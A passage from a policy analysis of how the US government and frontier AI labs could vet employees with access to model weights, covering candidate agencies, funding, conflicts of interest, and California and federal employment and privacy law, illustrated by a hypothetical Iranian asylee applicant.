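Escorts are also easier to arrange at a port than at an AI lab. A dockworker can see whether a visitor walks towards a restricted tank, but a person escorting an engineer has to understand what each command does, and a harmful command may look routine. Labs would probably need the two-person approvals that some already use, with the approver checking the code before it runs.

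If matches were rare, a lab that ran a simple search and found nobody would learn little about whether it had a spy. If people at a lab were on the terrorist watchlist as rarely as people at chemical plants, a lab with 5,000 employees would have about a one-in-eight chance of finding a match. Foreign recruitment at frontier labs could easily be more common than those matches, because the labs' work attracts intelligence services.

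### What a law for labs would have to add

Congress would first have to define what the law protects. It might cover the weights of models above a certain level of capability, along with the accounts and machines someone could use to copy them. The law should apply to everyone with access to any of these, including contractors and people who work from home. If it covered only the weights, it could miss an administrator who never opens the files but can give other people permission to copy them.

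The vetting would also have to look at foreign influence directly, as a clearance investigation does. It would take longer and be more intrusive than a port check. But frontier labs have far fewer employees than the country's ports, so deeper investigations of the people who can reach the weights might be manageable. The lab would still have to watch how people behave at work, as pathogen laboratories do.

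Congress would need a standard for refusal that suits this threat. "Terrorism security risk" is too narrow, and the clearance standard is too strict for people whose jobs would depend on the result. A middle standard would require specific evidence that a person is acting for a foreign state or is seriously vulnerable to pressure from one. Applicants could have the same right to a hearing and an unclassified summary as applicants in the port programme.

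A yes-or-no answer would protect workers' privacy but might be too crude for a lab. The agency could instead approve people for different kinds of access, still without telling the employer about their debts or relatives.

The records would need unusually strong protection. A foreign intelligence service that stole them would have a list of the people who can copy the weights, and deeper checks would add details the service could use to blackmail them. The agency could reduce the damage by holding less data and deleting it when people leave or the vetting programme ends.

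Congress would also have to decide how long the law should last. An expiry date would give it a chance to drop a scheme that didn't work. But when the chemical programme expired, plants immediately lost access to the watchlist, though they still had dangerous chemicals to guard. A law for labs could avoid this by letting the agency continue existing checks for a year or two while Congress debated renewal.

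## Which agency could sponsor the vetting?

Vetting a lab employee means requesting the check, investigating the person, deciding the case and paying for the work, and one agency need not do all four. For example, if the Treasury wanted a bank's security chief to read a secret warning, a Treasury official could nominate that person, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could process the application, and DCSA could investigate. The Treasury could then decide the case and pay the bill. An agency poorly suited to deciding cases about lab staff might therefore still be useful for investigating them.

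### Clearances without a classified contract

The Treasury could sponsor the vetting through a DHS programme that clears people at private companies with no classified contract. President Obama created the programme under the White House's *Executive Order 13549* (2010), which also covers police officers, firefighters and other state and local staff. Congress wrote it into law in 2015. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §662*, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to offer the application process to owners and operators of critical infrastructure, representatives of industry councils and information-sharing groups, and anyone else the Secretary selects.

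Obama added a related power in 2015 with Executive Order 13691, which deals with classified information about cyberattacks. The regulation that carries it out, reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 32.117.22 DHS CCIPP*, lets the DHS Secretary decide whether private partners are eligible for clearances so that the department can share such information with them.

A federal employee, not the lab, has to nominate lab staff, with a written justification and a senior official's approval. DHS's *Private Sector Clearance Program for Critical Infrastructure* lists the possible nominators, including DHS's security advisers and officials from the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector. According to CISA's *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection* (2022), nominees must have a role in CISA's mission. They qualify either by sitting on an industry council or by having both a job that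 involves protecting infrastructure and a need to know the information. Those who pass this stage fill in the usual security questionnaire.

The sponsoring agency decides whether the nominee is eligible for a clearance, normally no higher than Secret. To approve Top Secret, it must find, case by case, that the person has a "demonstrated and foreseeable need". Every other agency must accept the clearance, so if CISA sponsored a lab's security chief, the NSA could give that person a classified warning without a second investigation. The lab could keep a copy of the warning only if the Defense Department or another industrial security agency had accredited its premises.

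The programme is small. CISA expected about 550 nominations a year when it revised the nomination form in 2022, down from an earlier estimate of 660. Nominators use the same form for upgrades, renewals and changes of employer, so the number of new people may have been lower. The process is run by the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff, according to DHS's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*. In September 2023, about 7,800 people held clearances that DHS had sponsored, 89 percent of them at the Secret level, according to the National Archives' *State, Local, Tribal, Public Sector Policy Advisory Committee (SLTPS-PAC) Meeting Minutes* (2023). That total includes state and local officials, and DHS did not say how many worked for companies.

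If five labs each wanted clearances for 300 engineers, their 1,500 nominations would equal nearly three years of the programme's expected intake. DHS could hire more people to process the forms. The Secretary can include people outside the usual infrastructure jobs, so nobody would have to settle whether an AI lab counts as critical infrastructure. But the nominators would have trouble justifying the requests, because Obama left the ordinary rules on access unchanged, and under those rules each engineer must need to see classified information.

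An official would struggle to justify clearing every engineer for a secret briefing on how foreign services recruit people, because an unclassified talk would teach most of them what to look out for. Sponsors must also check periodically that the people they cleared still need access, and DHS began such a review in 2023. The programme could clear a lab's executives, its security chief and perhaps a dozen people who respond to attacks. The government would have to find another legal basis to vet hundreds of engineers who need no secrets. The programme also normally clears people no higher than Secret, which involves only the lighter investigation and so is a poor fit for people who can copy weights.

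The agencies that use the programme don't agree on how it works. Richard DeJausserand, the DHS official responsible for it, described a "significant disconnect" at a meeting transcribed in the National Archives' *State, Local, Tribal, and Private Sector Policy Advisory Committee* (2026). The Energy Department was nominating people without a clear policy on who could nominate whom. He planned to review and perhaps update Obama's 2010 order, and to set a standard process for clearances.

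By July, DHS had left the clearance process for a later phase of work, according to the National Archives' *State, Local, Tribal, and Private Sector Policy Advisory Committee (SLTPS-PAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). The committee, which is supposed to resolve such problems, had nine vacant seats for non-federal members and no member from CISA. DeJausserand told the committee about a Texas police officer on a child exploitation task force who had waited eight months for a clearance. A lab engineer would probably wait at least as long.

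### Could CISA run a larger programme?

CISA already processes the nominations of company staff and has worked with AI companies on cyber defence. Nevo wants it to help design screening for AI labs. But Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, reported in its June 2026 guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* that CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

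Cuts at CISA hit the division that works with outside partners especially hard, according to Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face 'standstill' amid cuts* (2026). In 2023 that division's head told the advisory committee how helpful it had been to brief cleared partners during Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Officials who know a company's people are best able to nominate them, so these losses matter even if DHS hires more clerks.

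CISA may also have lost influence over AI policy. When Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October, he gave it the job of coordinating the government's dealings with AI firms and infrastructure operators, which sounds much like CISA's own work. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. Being left out did not reduce CISA's legal powers, and Trump's June executive order still gives it a part in measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. CISA's staff losses are better evidence than its absence from the Force that it would struggle to run a large vetting scheme. But that absence would make it harder to get the people and money to recover from those losses.

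### The Defense Department and the NSA

DCSA would be the obvious investigator whichever agency sponsored the vetting. It already handles millions of investigations a year, so 1,500 engineers would add little to its workload, though they could still wait many months. Defense One reports an official's estimate that a purchasing overhaul favouring commercial products will also bring DCSA some 43,000 clearance requests a year.

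The Defense Department can sponsor lab staff only if they do classified work or have some other real need to see classified information. Its contracts with several labs would make the vetting easier to arrange, but they also make the department a customer with its own interests in how a lab behaves.

The NSA's AI Security Center has the clearest instruction to help labs, because Trump named it in NSPM-11 as the channel for partnerships that may include vetting. According to Horizon, the center belongs to an NSA unit that already helps military suppliers and other companies defend their networks. NSA intelligence might also reveal that a foreign service had recruited an engineer. But the center's experts specialise in computer security, so another agency would have to interview the engineer's former employers and neighbours.

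Under the June executive order, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", the powerful ones that developers can voluntarily share with the government before release. OpenAI and others have argued that a civilian agency should evaluate models instead. If the NSA also decided which staff could work on those models, a lab that disputed the NSA's assessment of a model would have to worry that the agency might reject its staff in response.

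### The Energy Department

The Energy Department has long experience clearing scientists. Under the Atomic Energy Act, it decides who may see nuclear weapons secrets, including at national laboratories that contractors run for it. DCSA generally conducts the investigations. Researchers at these laboratories publish some of their work and keep some of it secret, so the department has vetted people in a setting a little like an AI lab.

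The Department of Energy also has a reason to clear a few AI lab employees now. Its National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, according to CSET, the Georgetown research centre. A lab employee who helps with such tests might need to know which answers would help someone build a bomb, and the department could sponsor a clearance for that purpose. But its authority over nuclear secrets doesn't give it a general power to vet AI staff.

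The Department of Energy has weaker conflicts of interest than the Pentagon, but it still has some. It tests AI models, uses them in its own science projects and runs laboratories that compete with AI companies for researchers. An engineer who failed the vetting might wonder whether the department wanted to weaken a rival, though filling a few jobs at a national laboratory would be a weak motive.

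### The FBI and the Director of National Intelligence

The FBI investigates espionage and already checks people who handle dangerous pathogens. Government Executive (2026) reported that NSPM-11 also calls on the FBI to build close relationships with AI companies, but the aim is to get new models to national security staff faster. Section 4(c), on security partnerships, doesn't name the FBI. The FBI's files could be the most valuable part of any check, because they may contain suspicions that never led to a charge. But the FBI generally needs a specific law to search criminal records for a private employer.

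The FBI might also prefer to keep watching a suspect whom the lab would want to shut out immediately. If the FBI alone decided who passed the vetting, it could approve that person for reasons the lab didn't know about.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets the rules that other agencies apply. Its legal powers, as CustomsMobile reproduces them, include setting standards for the continuous vetting of people who have access to classified information or hold sensitive positions, which excludes a private engineer who has neither. The office could write a standard for lab staff if the President or Congress gave it the job, but it has no large staff of investigators. GAO also found that the office's data on clearance times were too unreliable to show what share of agencies met their goals, so labs would struggle to tell whether their own cases were unusually slow.

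The director, Jay Clayton, also leads the Super Intelligence Force, so he may have to negotiate AI policy with the labs' chief executives while his office writes the rules for vetting their employees.

### Commerce and its AI testers

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the broadest working relationship with the labs. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in letting CAISI test unreleased models, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Its staff are likely to know which jobs at a lab involve dangerous access, and could help decide whom to vet.

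They have no mandate to investigate people, however, and CAISI lacks permanent legal standing. The labs voluntarily let CAISI test their models, which could make it reluctant to refuse their best researchers. Trump left Commerce out of NSPM-11.

Another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, enforces export controls. If Commerce collected employees' travel histories and foreign contacts for vetting, its export officials might want the same information for an investigation of the lab. A company fighting an order like the one Anthropic received in June would also be dealing with the department that vetted its engineers. Congress could forbid export officials to use the vetting files, but labs might still doubt that the two offices would keep their work separate.

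### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen limits on the use of its models in autonomous weapons. SecureWorld reported that a federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". Trump then issued NSPM-11, which ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The dispute was still going in October.

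If the Pentagon had sponsored the vetting of 300 Anthropic engineers before the dispute began, and the company had needed its approval to let them handle model weights, withdrawing the sponsorship could have stopped much of Anthropic's research, including work unrelated to the military. The possibility of withdrawal alone would have given officials a powerful way to press the company to change its position on weapons.

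There appears to be no public evidence that the Pentagon has used clearance decisions against Anthropic's employees. Defence contractors face a similar conflict, since the department that buys their products also decides whether their staff may see its secrets. But when an engineer loses a clearance, an aircraft maker can move them to work on civilian jets. A frontier lab could not reassign staff this way if the vetting covered its ordinary commercial work.

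Existing safeguards protect people better in adjudication than in sponsorship. An adjudicator has to apply published guidelines to the individual, and working for a company that officials dislike is not one of the grounds for refusal. A contractor's employee can ask for a hearing. But if a sponsor stops requesting checks, or says they are no longer needed, there is no finding against the person and may be nothing to appeal. Deliberate delay would also be hard to prove, because ordinary cases already take months.

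A conflict can also make an agency too lenient. An agency that depends on a lab's model has a reason to quickly approve the people who maintain it. The White House allows agencies to keep working with a disfavoured company for up to a year at a time if they need the company for purposes such as testing or sharing threat intelligence. Breaking Defense noted that the NSA reportedly had such a need. One part of the Pentagon could therefore disfavour Anthropic while another wanted its engineers at work.

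A personnel decision in the spring suggests that the dispute spread beyond contracts. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as CAISI's director after four days, when White House officials raised concerns about his ties to Anthropic. According to SecureWorld, Burns had moved across the country and given up Anthropic equity to take the post. Officials can have good reasons to worry about a tester's links with a company, and this was a political decision about a senior official, so it does not show how an adjudicator would treat an ordinary engineer. Still, the officials treated a connection with one lab as a problem in itself, and a vetting scheme would have to prevent officials from treating that lab's employees the same way.

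To reduce the conflict, an agency that neither buys from the labs nor regulates them could request the vetting and make the decisions, with DCSA only collecting facts. No current candidate fits perfectly. DHS is fairly independent but short of staff. A panel from several agencies could decide disputed cases, which would make it harder for one department to punish a company, though the President could still pressure all of them.

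| Agency | Legal basis for vetting lab staff now | Ties to labs | Ability to investigate | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS and CISA | Can clear private staff who need classified information | Cyber defence work, weakened by staff losses | Small office that processes applications | Fewer than most; little power over labs |
| Defense Department and DCSA | Classified contracts and other real needs for secrets | Large contracts with several labs | The most investigators, but long waits | Customer in a dispute with one lab |
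| NSA's AI Security Center | May assist under NSPM-11, within existing law | Security partnerships | Intelligence and technical skill; few field interviews | Judges the labs' models and uses them |
| Energy Department | Can clear people who need nuclear secrets | Model tests and shared science projects | Decides cases; DCSA generally investigates | Tester, user and rival employer |
| FBI | Specific laws, none covering AI labs generally | Investigates attacks on companies | Strong files and counterintelligence agents | May want to watch a suspect the lab wants out |
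| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Sets standards for classified access and sensitive jobs | Security partnerships; its director leads the new Force | Mostly policy staff | Negotiates with labs over wider AI policy |
| Commerce and CAISI | No personnel vetting scheme for labs | Tests models from all the major labs | No background investigators at CAISI | Controls exports but needs the labs' cooperation |

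### Who would pay?

The government pays for the investigation when a defence contractor's employee needs a clearance. In the DHS programme, the agency that sponsors a person normally reimburses DHS for processing the application, unless the two agree otherwise. Reimbursement can go wrong even when few people are involved. DeJausserand told the January meeting that the Treasury was asking DHS to pay for clearances even though the two departments had no agreement.

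The one and a half staff posts for DHS's own share of the work cost only about $302,000 a year, or roughly $550 for each expected nomination. That excludes the background investigation, which takes far more work. An agency that sponsored 1,500 engineers would have to pay for all of this from a budget that Congress had approved for other things, and Trump provided no money for it in NSPM-11.

Frontier labs could afford to pay for the vetting, and it seems fair that they bear some of the cost of protecting their own property. But an agency normally has to hand the fees it collects to the Treasury unless Congress lets it keep them, so it could charge the labs and still be unable to hire more investigators. Port workers pay for their own cards, but lab employees shouldn't have to pay for checks that mainly protect their employer and the public.

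A fee should cover the cost of the check whether the person passes or fails. If labs could choose between agencies, an agency that depended on their fees might be tempted to approve people faster than its rivals. A flat charge per person could also be a burden for a new company with one promising model and little revenue. And if the fees bought faster service, a commercial engineer might get an investigator before a soldier did. Congress could keep soldiers from waiting behind commercial engineers by paying for a separate team.

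### What would need a new order or law?

Existing rules let the government vet lab staff who need classified warnings. CISA or another agency can sponsor a lab's security chief and pay for the vetting from money it already has. DCSA can investigate, and the sponsor can then decide whether to clear the chief. Agreements between departments would help more than new legislation.

The AI reserve in NSPM-11 might give agencies a reason to vet a few more people. Trump told the Office of Personnel Management to start building a pool of experts from outside government who could help with AI and national security when needed. A lab researcher who joined it and worked on a classified problem could qualify for a clearance, because agencies can clear outside experts who act on their behalf. But an agency could not enrol every engineer at a lab just to investigate them.

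The President could probably go further by executive order if the checks were voluntary. He could name a civilian sponsor, tell DCSA to investigate engineers who consent, and have the Director of National Intelligence write a standard for advising the engineers' employers. The agencies would still need suitable funds and lawful ways to collect and share the records. DHS refused to run a voluntary watchlist check for chemical plants, which shows that officials may not think a general instruction is enough.

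Congress would have to pass a law to make the checks compulsory for private labs, to have the FBI routinely run criminal record checks on their staff, or to let an agency keep the fees. A law could also stop a later President from moving the decisions to a department that is in a dispute with one of the companies, which an executive order can't reliably do.

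## What do employment and privacy laws allow?

Until Congress makes vetting compulsory, a lab has to vet applicants under laws written mostly for ordinary jobs. Suppose Leila, an engineer from Iran, applies to a frontier lab in San Francisco for a job that would let her copy model weights. The lab has no classified contract. Leila has asylum in the United States but no green card yet. She is behind on her loan payments, spent two weeks in hospital with depression in 2019, and has a brother who works for a state-owned telephone company in Tehran. The government's security questionnaire covers all of these subjects, but an employer can ask about some of them only at certain times and has to be careful how it uses the answers.

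### The advertisement

The lab would probably break federal law if it advertised the job to US citizens only. 8 USC 1324b, part of the Immigration and Nationality Act, bars employers with more than three workers from rejecting applicants because of their citizenship status. It protects citizens, refugees, most permanent residents and people with asylum, like Leila. It does not protect engineers on temporary work visas, although California's rules on immigration status may.

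An employer may hire only citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, or if the Attorney General decides that the restriction is essential for doing business with the government. A defence contractor can therefore require citizenship for a job that needs a clearance, but an AI lab with no classified contract can't, because the requirement would come only from its own policy.

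In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX over a similar policy. It alleged that from September 2018 to May 2022 SpaceX discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and refused to consider them. SpaceX was hiring cooks and dishwashers at the time, as well as software and rocket engineers. The company had claimed that export law let it hire only citizens and permanent residents. The department replied that export law has no such rule and lets refugees and people with asylum see controlled technology without a licence, as citizens can.

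No judge decided whether SpaceX had discriminated. The company sued in a Texas federal court, arguing that the Justice Department's system of in-house judges was unconstitutional, and the court blocked the proceedings in November 2023, as JURIST's *US federal court blocks DOJ proceedings against SpaceX* (2023) reported. The Trump administration later asked the court to lift the block so that it could drop the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Seeks to Drop SpaceX Anti-Immigrant Hiring Accusations* (2025). The department dropped it on 21 February 2025, before SpaceX had answered the complaint. The Office of the Chief Administrative Hearing Officer's *Order Confirming Dismissal* (2025) states that the dismissal was "with prejudice", so the department can't bring the same case again.

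A lab would be unwise to treat this result as permission, because the statute hasn't changed and a rejected applicant can still file a charge with the department and later bring a complaint without its support. Another export order like the June letter to Anthropic wouldn't justify rejecting Leila either, because people with asylum aren't foreign persons under export law.

### The application form

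When Leila applies, the California Consumer Privacy Act requires the lab to tell her what kinds of information it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep it. The lab may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to those purposes. She can later ask for a copy of her information and have mistakes corrected. From 1 January 2027, if the lab lets software make hiring decisions with little human involvement, it must also warn applicants and explain the decisions.

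An AI lab may ask an applicant whether she can lawfully work in the United States, whether she has another job, and whether a foreign government has ever paid her. Questions about relatives abroad and foreign travel are riskier. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 workers to discriminate by national origin, and the answers could become evidence of such discrimination. The lab should ask every applicant for the job the same questions, including those born in the United States, and be able to explain how the answers affect its decision to give someone access to model weights.

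A lab must wait to ask about some subjects until it has made a conditional offer, which it can withdraw if a check turns up a lawful reason. Before that offer, California's Fair Chance Act forbids most employers to ask about convictions. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids them to ask about disabilities, so the lab can't yet ask about an applicant's time in hospital. Under California law, the lab can read an applicant's public social media posts but can't ask for a password or make the applicant open a private account during the interview.

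A lab using the "Private SF-86" in the SL5 draft standard would have to ask its questions in stages. If it copied the government's questions on crime and mental health and gave applicants the whole form at the start, it would break at least two laws.

### After a conditional offer

Once the lab has made Leila a conditional offer, it can check for convictions. It can't use an arrest that didn't lead to a conviction or a record that a court has sealed, and San Francisco's ordinance generally excludes convictions more than seven years old. If the lab finds a recent conviction, it has to consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and how it relates to the job. A conviction for stealing trade secrets would be relevant to a job handling model weights, but one for driving without a licence probably wouldn't.

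At this stage, federal law also allows medical questions, provided that the lab asks them of everyone entering the same kind of job. California also requires each question to be job-related and necessary for the business, so the lab would struggle to justify asking an engineer about a hospital stay from several years ago. The lab must keep any medical information it obtains confidential and separate from the ordinary personnel file.

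The lab has more freedom to look into Leila's debts. California bars employers from using credit reports for most jobs. It makes an exception for jobs with access to valuable trade secrets that the company takes reasonable steps to protect, and model weights should qualify.

An AI lab can't give a job applicant a lie detector test, because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act forbids most private employers even to suggest one. If someone stole model weights, the lab could ask an employee to take a polygraph only if that employee had access to the weights and the lab reasonably suspected them of involvement. The act would also require written notice and other safeguards.

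The lab might hire an investigation firm to find out about the brother. The lab would then have to follow the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers employment reports as well as credit reports. The U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* requires the lab to tell Leila in a separate document that it may obtain a report, and to get her written permission.

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) adds duties when a lab gets an outside firm's report on a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. Under *Civil Code section 1786.16*, the lab has to name the firm, explain the nature and scope of the investigation, and give Leila a box to tick if she wants a copy of the report. If she ticks it, the lab must send her the copy within three business days of receiving the report. Leila can't sign this right away, because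 the remedies section of the *2010 California Code* makes any waiver void.

Small mistakes in background checks can be expensive for employers. Walmart checked Tina Parsonage's background after she accepted a job there in 2018. Its 14-page disclosure listed six screening firms and gave a number to call to find out which one it had used. She got the job but sued over the disclosure. In February 2026 the California Court of Appeal held in *Parsonage v. Wal-Mart Associates, Inc* (2026) that an applicant can recover $10,000 for a violation of ICRAA, the state's background-check law, without showing any other harm. JD Supra's *New Court of Appeal Rulings Find Actual Damages Not Required to Litigate* (2026) reports that another California appeals court had ruled the same way in *Yeh v. Barrington Pacific*.

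If a lab made one such mistake under ICRAA with 300 engineers and each sued separately, the lab could owe $3 million plus their lawyers' fees. The engineers couldn't claim the fixed sum in a class action.

### The rejection

Suppose the firm reports that Iranian intelligence could pressure Leila through her brother, and that her debts would make her easier to recruit. If the lab wants to withdraw the offer because of the report, federal law requires it to first give her a copy and a description of her rights. She could then show, for example, that her brother left the telephone company two years ago. If the lab relied on a conviction, the Fair Chance Act would also require it to notify her in writing and give her at least five business days to reply.

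Leila could still claim discrimination. The lab would argue that it rejected her because of her brother's employer, not because she is Iranian. A court would ask whether the lab would treat a Chicago-born engineer the same way if that engineer's brother worked at the same company. If the lab accepts the Chicago engineer's assurance that the brother is harmless but rejects Leila's, she has a good case.

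A rule applied equally to everyone can also be unlawful if it falls much more heavily on people of one national origin. The lab would have to show that the rule was related to the job and necessary for the business. That argument is reasonable for a job with access to model weights, but weaker if the lab already requires two people to approve every copy and limits how fast data can leave. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to largely stop enforcing this kind of claim, but applicants can still sue, and California has its own law.

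### Exceptions that depend on the government

Under Title VII's national security exception, section 703(g), an employer may refuse to hire or keep someone who hasn't met a national security requirement for the job or for entering the place where it is done. The requirement must belong to a security programme under a federal statute or an executive order. For example, a defence contractor can use the exception if an applicant fails to get a clearance that the job requires.

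The lab can't use it against Leila because no statute or executive order imposes a requirement on her job, even if the lab runs an excellent security programme. Help with vetting under NSPM-11 wouldn't change this, because the help is voluntary and Trump set no standard that she has to meet. A lab that followed an agency's advice would therefore have less legal protection than one that obeyed an agency's order.

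Several other employment rules have similar exceptions:

| Rule | Exception | Why this lab can't use it |
|---|---|---|
| California's ban on job discrimination | Federal or state security regulations that apply to the job | No such regulation covers its commercial work |
| Fair Chance Act | A law requires the employer to check criminal records | No law does |
| California's ban on asking about past cannabis use | The job requires a federal background investigation or clearance | The lab has no such jobs |
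| ICRAA's limits on old information | A government regulator explicitly requires the employer to look for it | No regulator does |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act's duty to show the report first | A federal agency is investigating access to classified information | The lab isn't a federal agency |
| Employee Polygraph Protection Act | A federal agency tests certain contractors' staff for counterintelligence reasons | The lab isn't such a contractor |

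The polygraph exception might apply more broadly than the others, because it covers employees of Defense Department contractors and, on its face, doesn't require a classified contract. If the lab sold the Pentagon an ordinary chatbot, the government might be able to polygraph the lab's engineers, but the lab still couldn't test them itself.

A statute that required government approval for access to weights could let labs use several of these exceptions, including section 703(g). Labs could use the citizenship exception only if the statute also required them to hire citizens. If it let non-citizens apply for approval, the lab would still have to consider Leila.

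### Does California block counterintelligence checks?

Tom Lyons thinks ICRAA in effect prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence. Lyons spent a career at the CIA and co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies and universities defend themselves against economic espionage. In his *Written Testimony* (Lyons, 2026) to the Senate Judiciary Committee, he objected to the law's requirements for disclosure, consent and copies. He wrote that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

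He has a point about the copies. If Leila really were working for Iranian intelligence, her handlers could learn from the report what had given her away and prepare the next recruit better. An informant might also refuse to talk to an investigator if the subject could read the report.

But ICRAA doesn't forbid the check, and it covers less than Lyons suggests. *Civil Code section 1786.2* defines a reporting agency as someone who collects information for fees or dues in order to furnish reports to third parties, which a lab's own security team doesn't do. *Civil Code section 1786.55* leaves the law on an employer's own background investigations unchanged, except for the requirements in *Civil Code section 1786.53*. If the team obtains public records such as convictions or court judgments, the lab must give the applicant copies within seven days. The applicant can waive this right, but the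 lab must still provide the copies if it rejects the applicant because of the records.

A lab could therefore have its own staff interview Leila's former colleagues and write an assessment, and ICRAA would not require the lab to send it to her. Root & Rebound's *What rules govern California employers who run in-house checks?*, a guide for people with criminal records, confirms that applicants have fewer rights when an employer does the work itself. In-house teams suit the largest labs best, since a start-up with 40 employees would probably have to hire a firm and follow the disclosure rules.

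The California Consumer Privacy Act may limit this way around ICRAA. Leila could ask the lab for the personal information it holds about her, which might include notes and conclusions from an in-house assessment. The act has exceptions, such as one for legally privileged material, but none plainly covers counterintelligence. Lyons names ICRAA only as an example of the state laws he objects to, so the privacy act could support his wider complaint.

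ICRAA also has an exception for suspected misconduct, which lets an employer hire a firm to investigate someone without telling them, asking their permission or sending them a copy of the report. This would help if the lab found that an engineer had hidden a second salary from a foreign military university. It wouldn't cover routine screening of every applicant, or an investigation based only on someone having a brother in Tehran, because that isn't misconduct. Seyfarth notes that some duties still apply if the employer takes action against the person.

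Sources also have more protection than Lyons implies. The *Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act* lets a firm withhold the names of people who gave it information solely for the report, unless the applicant sues and obtains them through the court. An applicant might still guess who talked, especially if only one former manager knew about a particular trip.

Other parts of the act could hamper an outside firm more than the copies do. The firm generally can't report adverse information more than seven years old, so it might have to leave out an applicant's work for a foreign intelligence service nine years ago. If a neighbour says something damaging in an interview, the firm must try to confirm it with another source unless the neighbour is the best possible source. The second rule seems sensible for any vetting scheme, since neighbours can be mistaken or malicious.

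Lyons tells the committee about several serious thefts, including those from Google and Apple, but gives no example of a check that ICRAA stopped. A survey of labs that had dropped or weakened checks because of the law would be better evidence. For now, ICRAA looks like a real obstacle to labs hiring outside investigators, but a much smaller one to labs running checks themselves.

### Leaving the sensitive facts with the government

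Just Security suggests one remedy, which is for an agency to send the lab only a recommendation. For example, if the FBI knew that an Iranian officer had asked about an employee, it could advise the lab not to give her access to model weights.

This would largely avoid ICRAA. The act excludes agencies that keep records mainly for law enforcement, which should cover the FBI. DCSA keeps records mainly for personnel vetting, so it may not qualify, but it wouldn't be a reporting agency if it gave its advice free. If it charged labs for the vetting, a court might have to decide whether a lab that paid had bought a report from a reporting agency, even if California couldn't regulate DCSA itself. If Congress authorised the fees, it could add a sentence to settle this.

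The recommendation would protect the agency's sources, but a foreign service could still watch which of its recruits labs turned away and learn which ones the government had noticed.

If Leila sued for discrimination, the lab could explain that an agency had advised against her, but it might have no evidence that the advice rested on anything except her nationality. The agency could refuse to release its evidence. Section 703(g) wouldn't help the lab, because Leila hadn't failed a government requirement. A lab might reasonably ask for an unclassified summary before acting on the agency's advice, and Leila should have a chance to answer it.

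The agency would also have to obey the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs files that agencies retrieve by a person's name or number. It would have to publish a notice describing the files and tell people on the form what legal authority it had to ask for the information, how it would use their answers and what would happen if they refused to answer. It could keep only information that was relevant and necessary to a purpose assigned to it by law. Where practicable, it would have to ask the person directly for information that might count against them.

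Before the agency sent the lab a recommendation, it would need the person's written consent or a published "routine use" that allowed the disclosure. It would also have to make reasonable efforts to check that the information was accurate, complete and up to date. It would normally have to record the date and recipient of the recommendation. With limited exceptions, it couldn't keep records of how someone had used First Amendment rights, such as by attending a protest.

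People covered by the act can normally see their files and ask for corrections, but agencies can exempt some classified and law enforcement records. Another exemption protects confidential sources in investigations for federal jobs, federal contracts or access to classified information, but not for commercial lab jobs. An investigator who promised secrecy to Leila's former manager might therefore need a different exemption or a new law to keep that promise. Someone who sues for damages generally has to prove that the agency broke the act intentionally or wilfully and caused actual loss, which is much harder than winning $10,000 under ICRAA.

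Leila would have none of these rights, because the act covers only citizens and permanent residents. Researchers on temporary visas would lack them too. An agency could give people outside the act similar rights in its own rules before it started vetting. Otherwise, they would have the least power to correct the scheme's mistakes, even though it would examine them most closely.

### Overriding the state rule

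Just Security's other remedy is for Congress to override ICRAA and similar state laws for defined sensitive AI jobs, while leaving their other protections in place. Lyons makes a broader proposal, that Congress preempt ICRAA and give technology companies federal authority to check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence, a test the government normally applies to companies. If Congress used his wording, a company that makes food delivery apps might be able to investigate its software engineers without telling them.

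The narrower version could cover only people who can copy weights, disable a model's safeguards or give others the ability to do either. A recruiter or a lawyer at the same lab would keep the usual rights.

Even if Congress overrode California's law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would still require the lab to show Leila the firm's report before rejecting her because of it. To keep the report secret, Congress would have to change that act too. A possible model is the act's existing national security exception, which lets an agency withhold a report during certain investigations but requires it to hand over a copy afterwards, with any classified information removed.

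Congress should be careful about removing the applicant's right to a copy of the background report, because these reports contain mistakes. Parsonage said hers wrongly described a driving offence as involving a commercial vehicle. That error didn't lose her the job, but an engineer could lose a career if a firm confused them with someone of the same name at a Chinese military institute. A summary that left out sources and methods would let the engineer correct the mistake while revealing much less to a real spy.

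The government recommendation is the more useful of the two remedies for facts that come from intelligence files, which a private firm couldn't obtain however much Congress relaxed the disclosure rules. Overriding those rules would mostly help labs that rely on outside investigators, and only Congress could do that.

Some of Lyons's other proposals might help labs more. He wants mandatory counterintelligence assessments for every federal contractor and grant recipient, which could cover labs whose government contracts are unclassified. If the law made passing an assessment a condition of a job, section 703(g) might protect a lab that rejected someone who failed. He also wants the government to designate particular recruitment programmes and front organisations as tools of economic espionage, and to make it a crime to knowingly take money from them. A lab could then ask every applicant about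 those payments, regardless of nationality. Leila could truthfully answer no, and the question wouldn't involve her brother's job.

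## What are the civil-liberties objections, and how are they answered?

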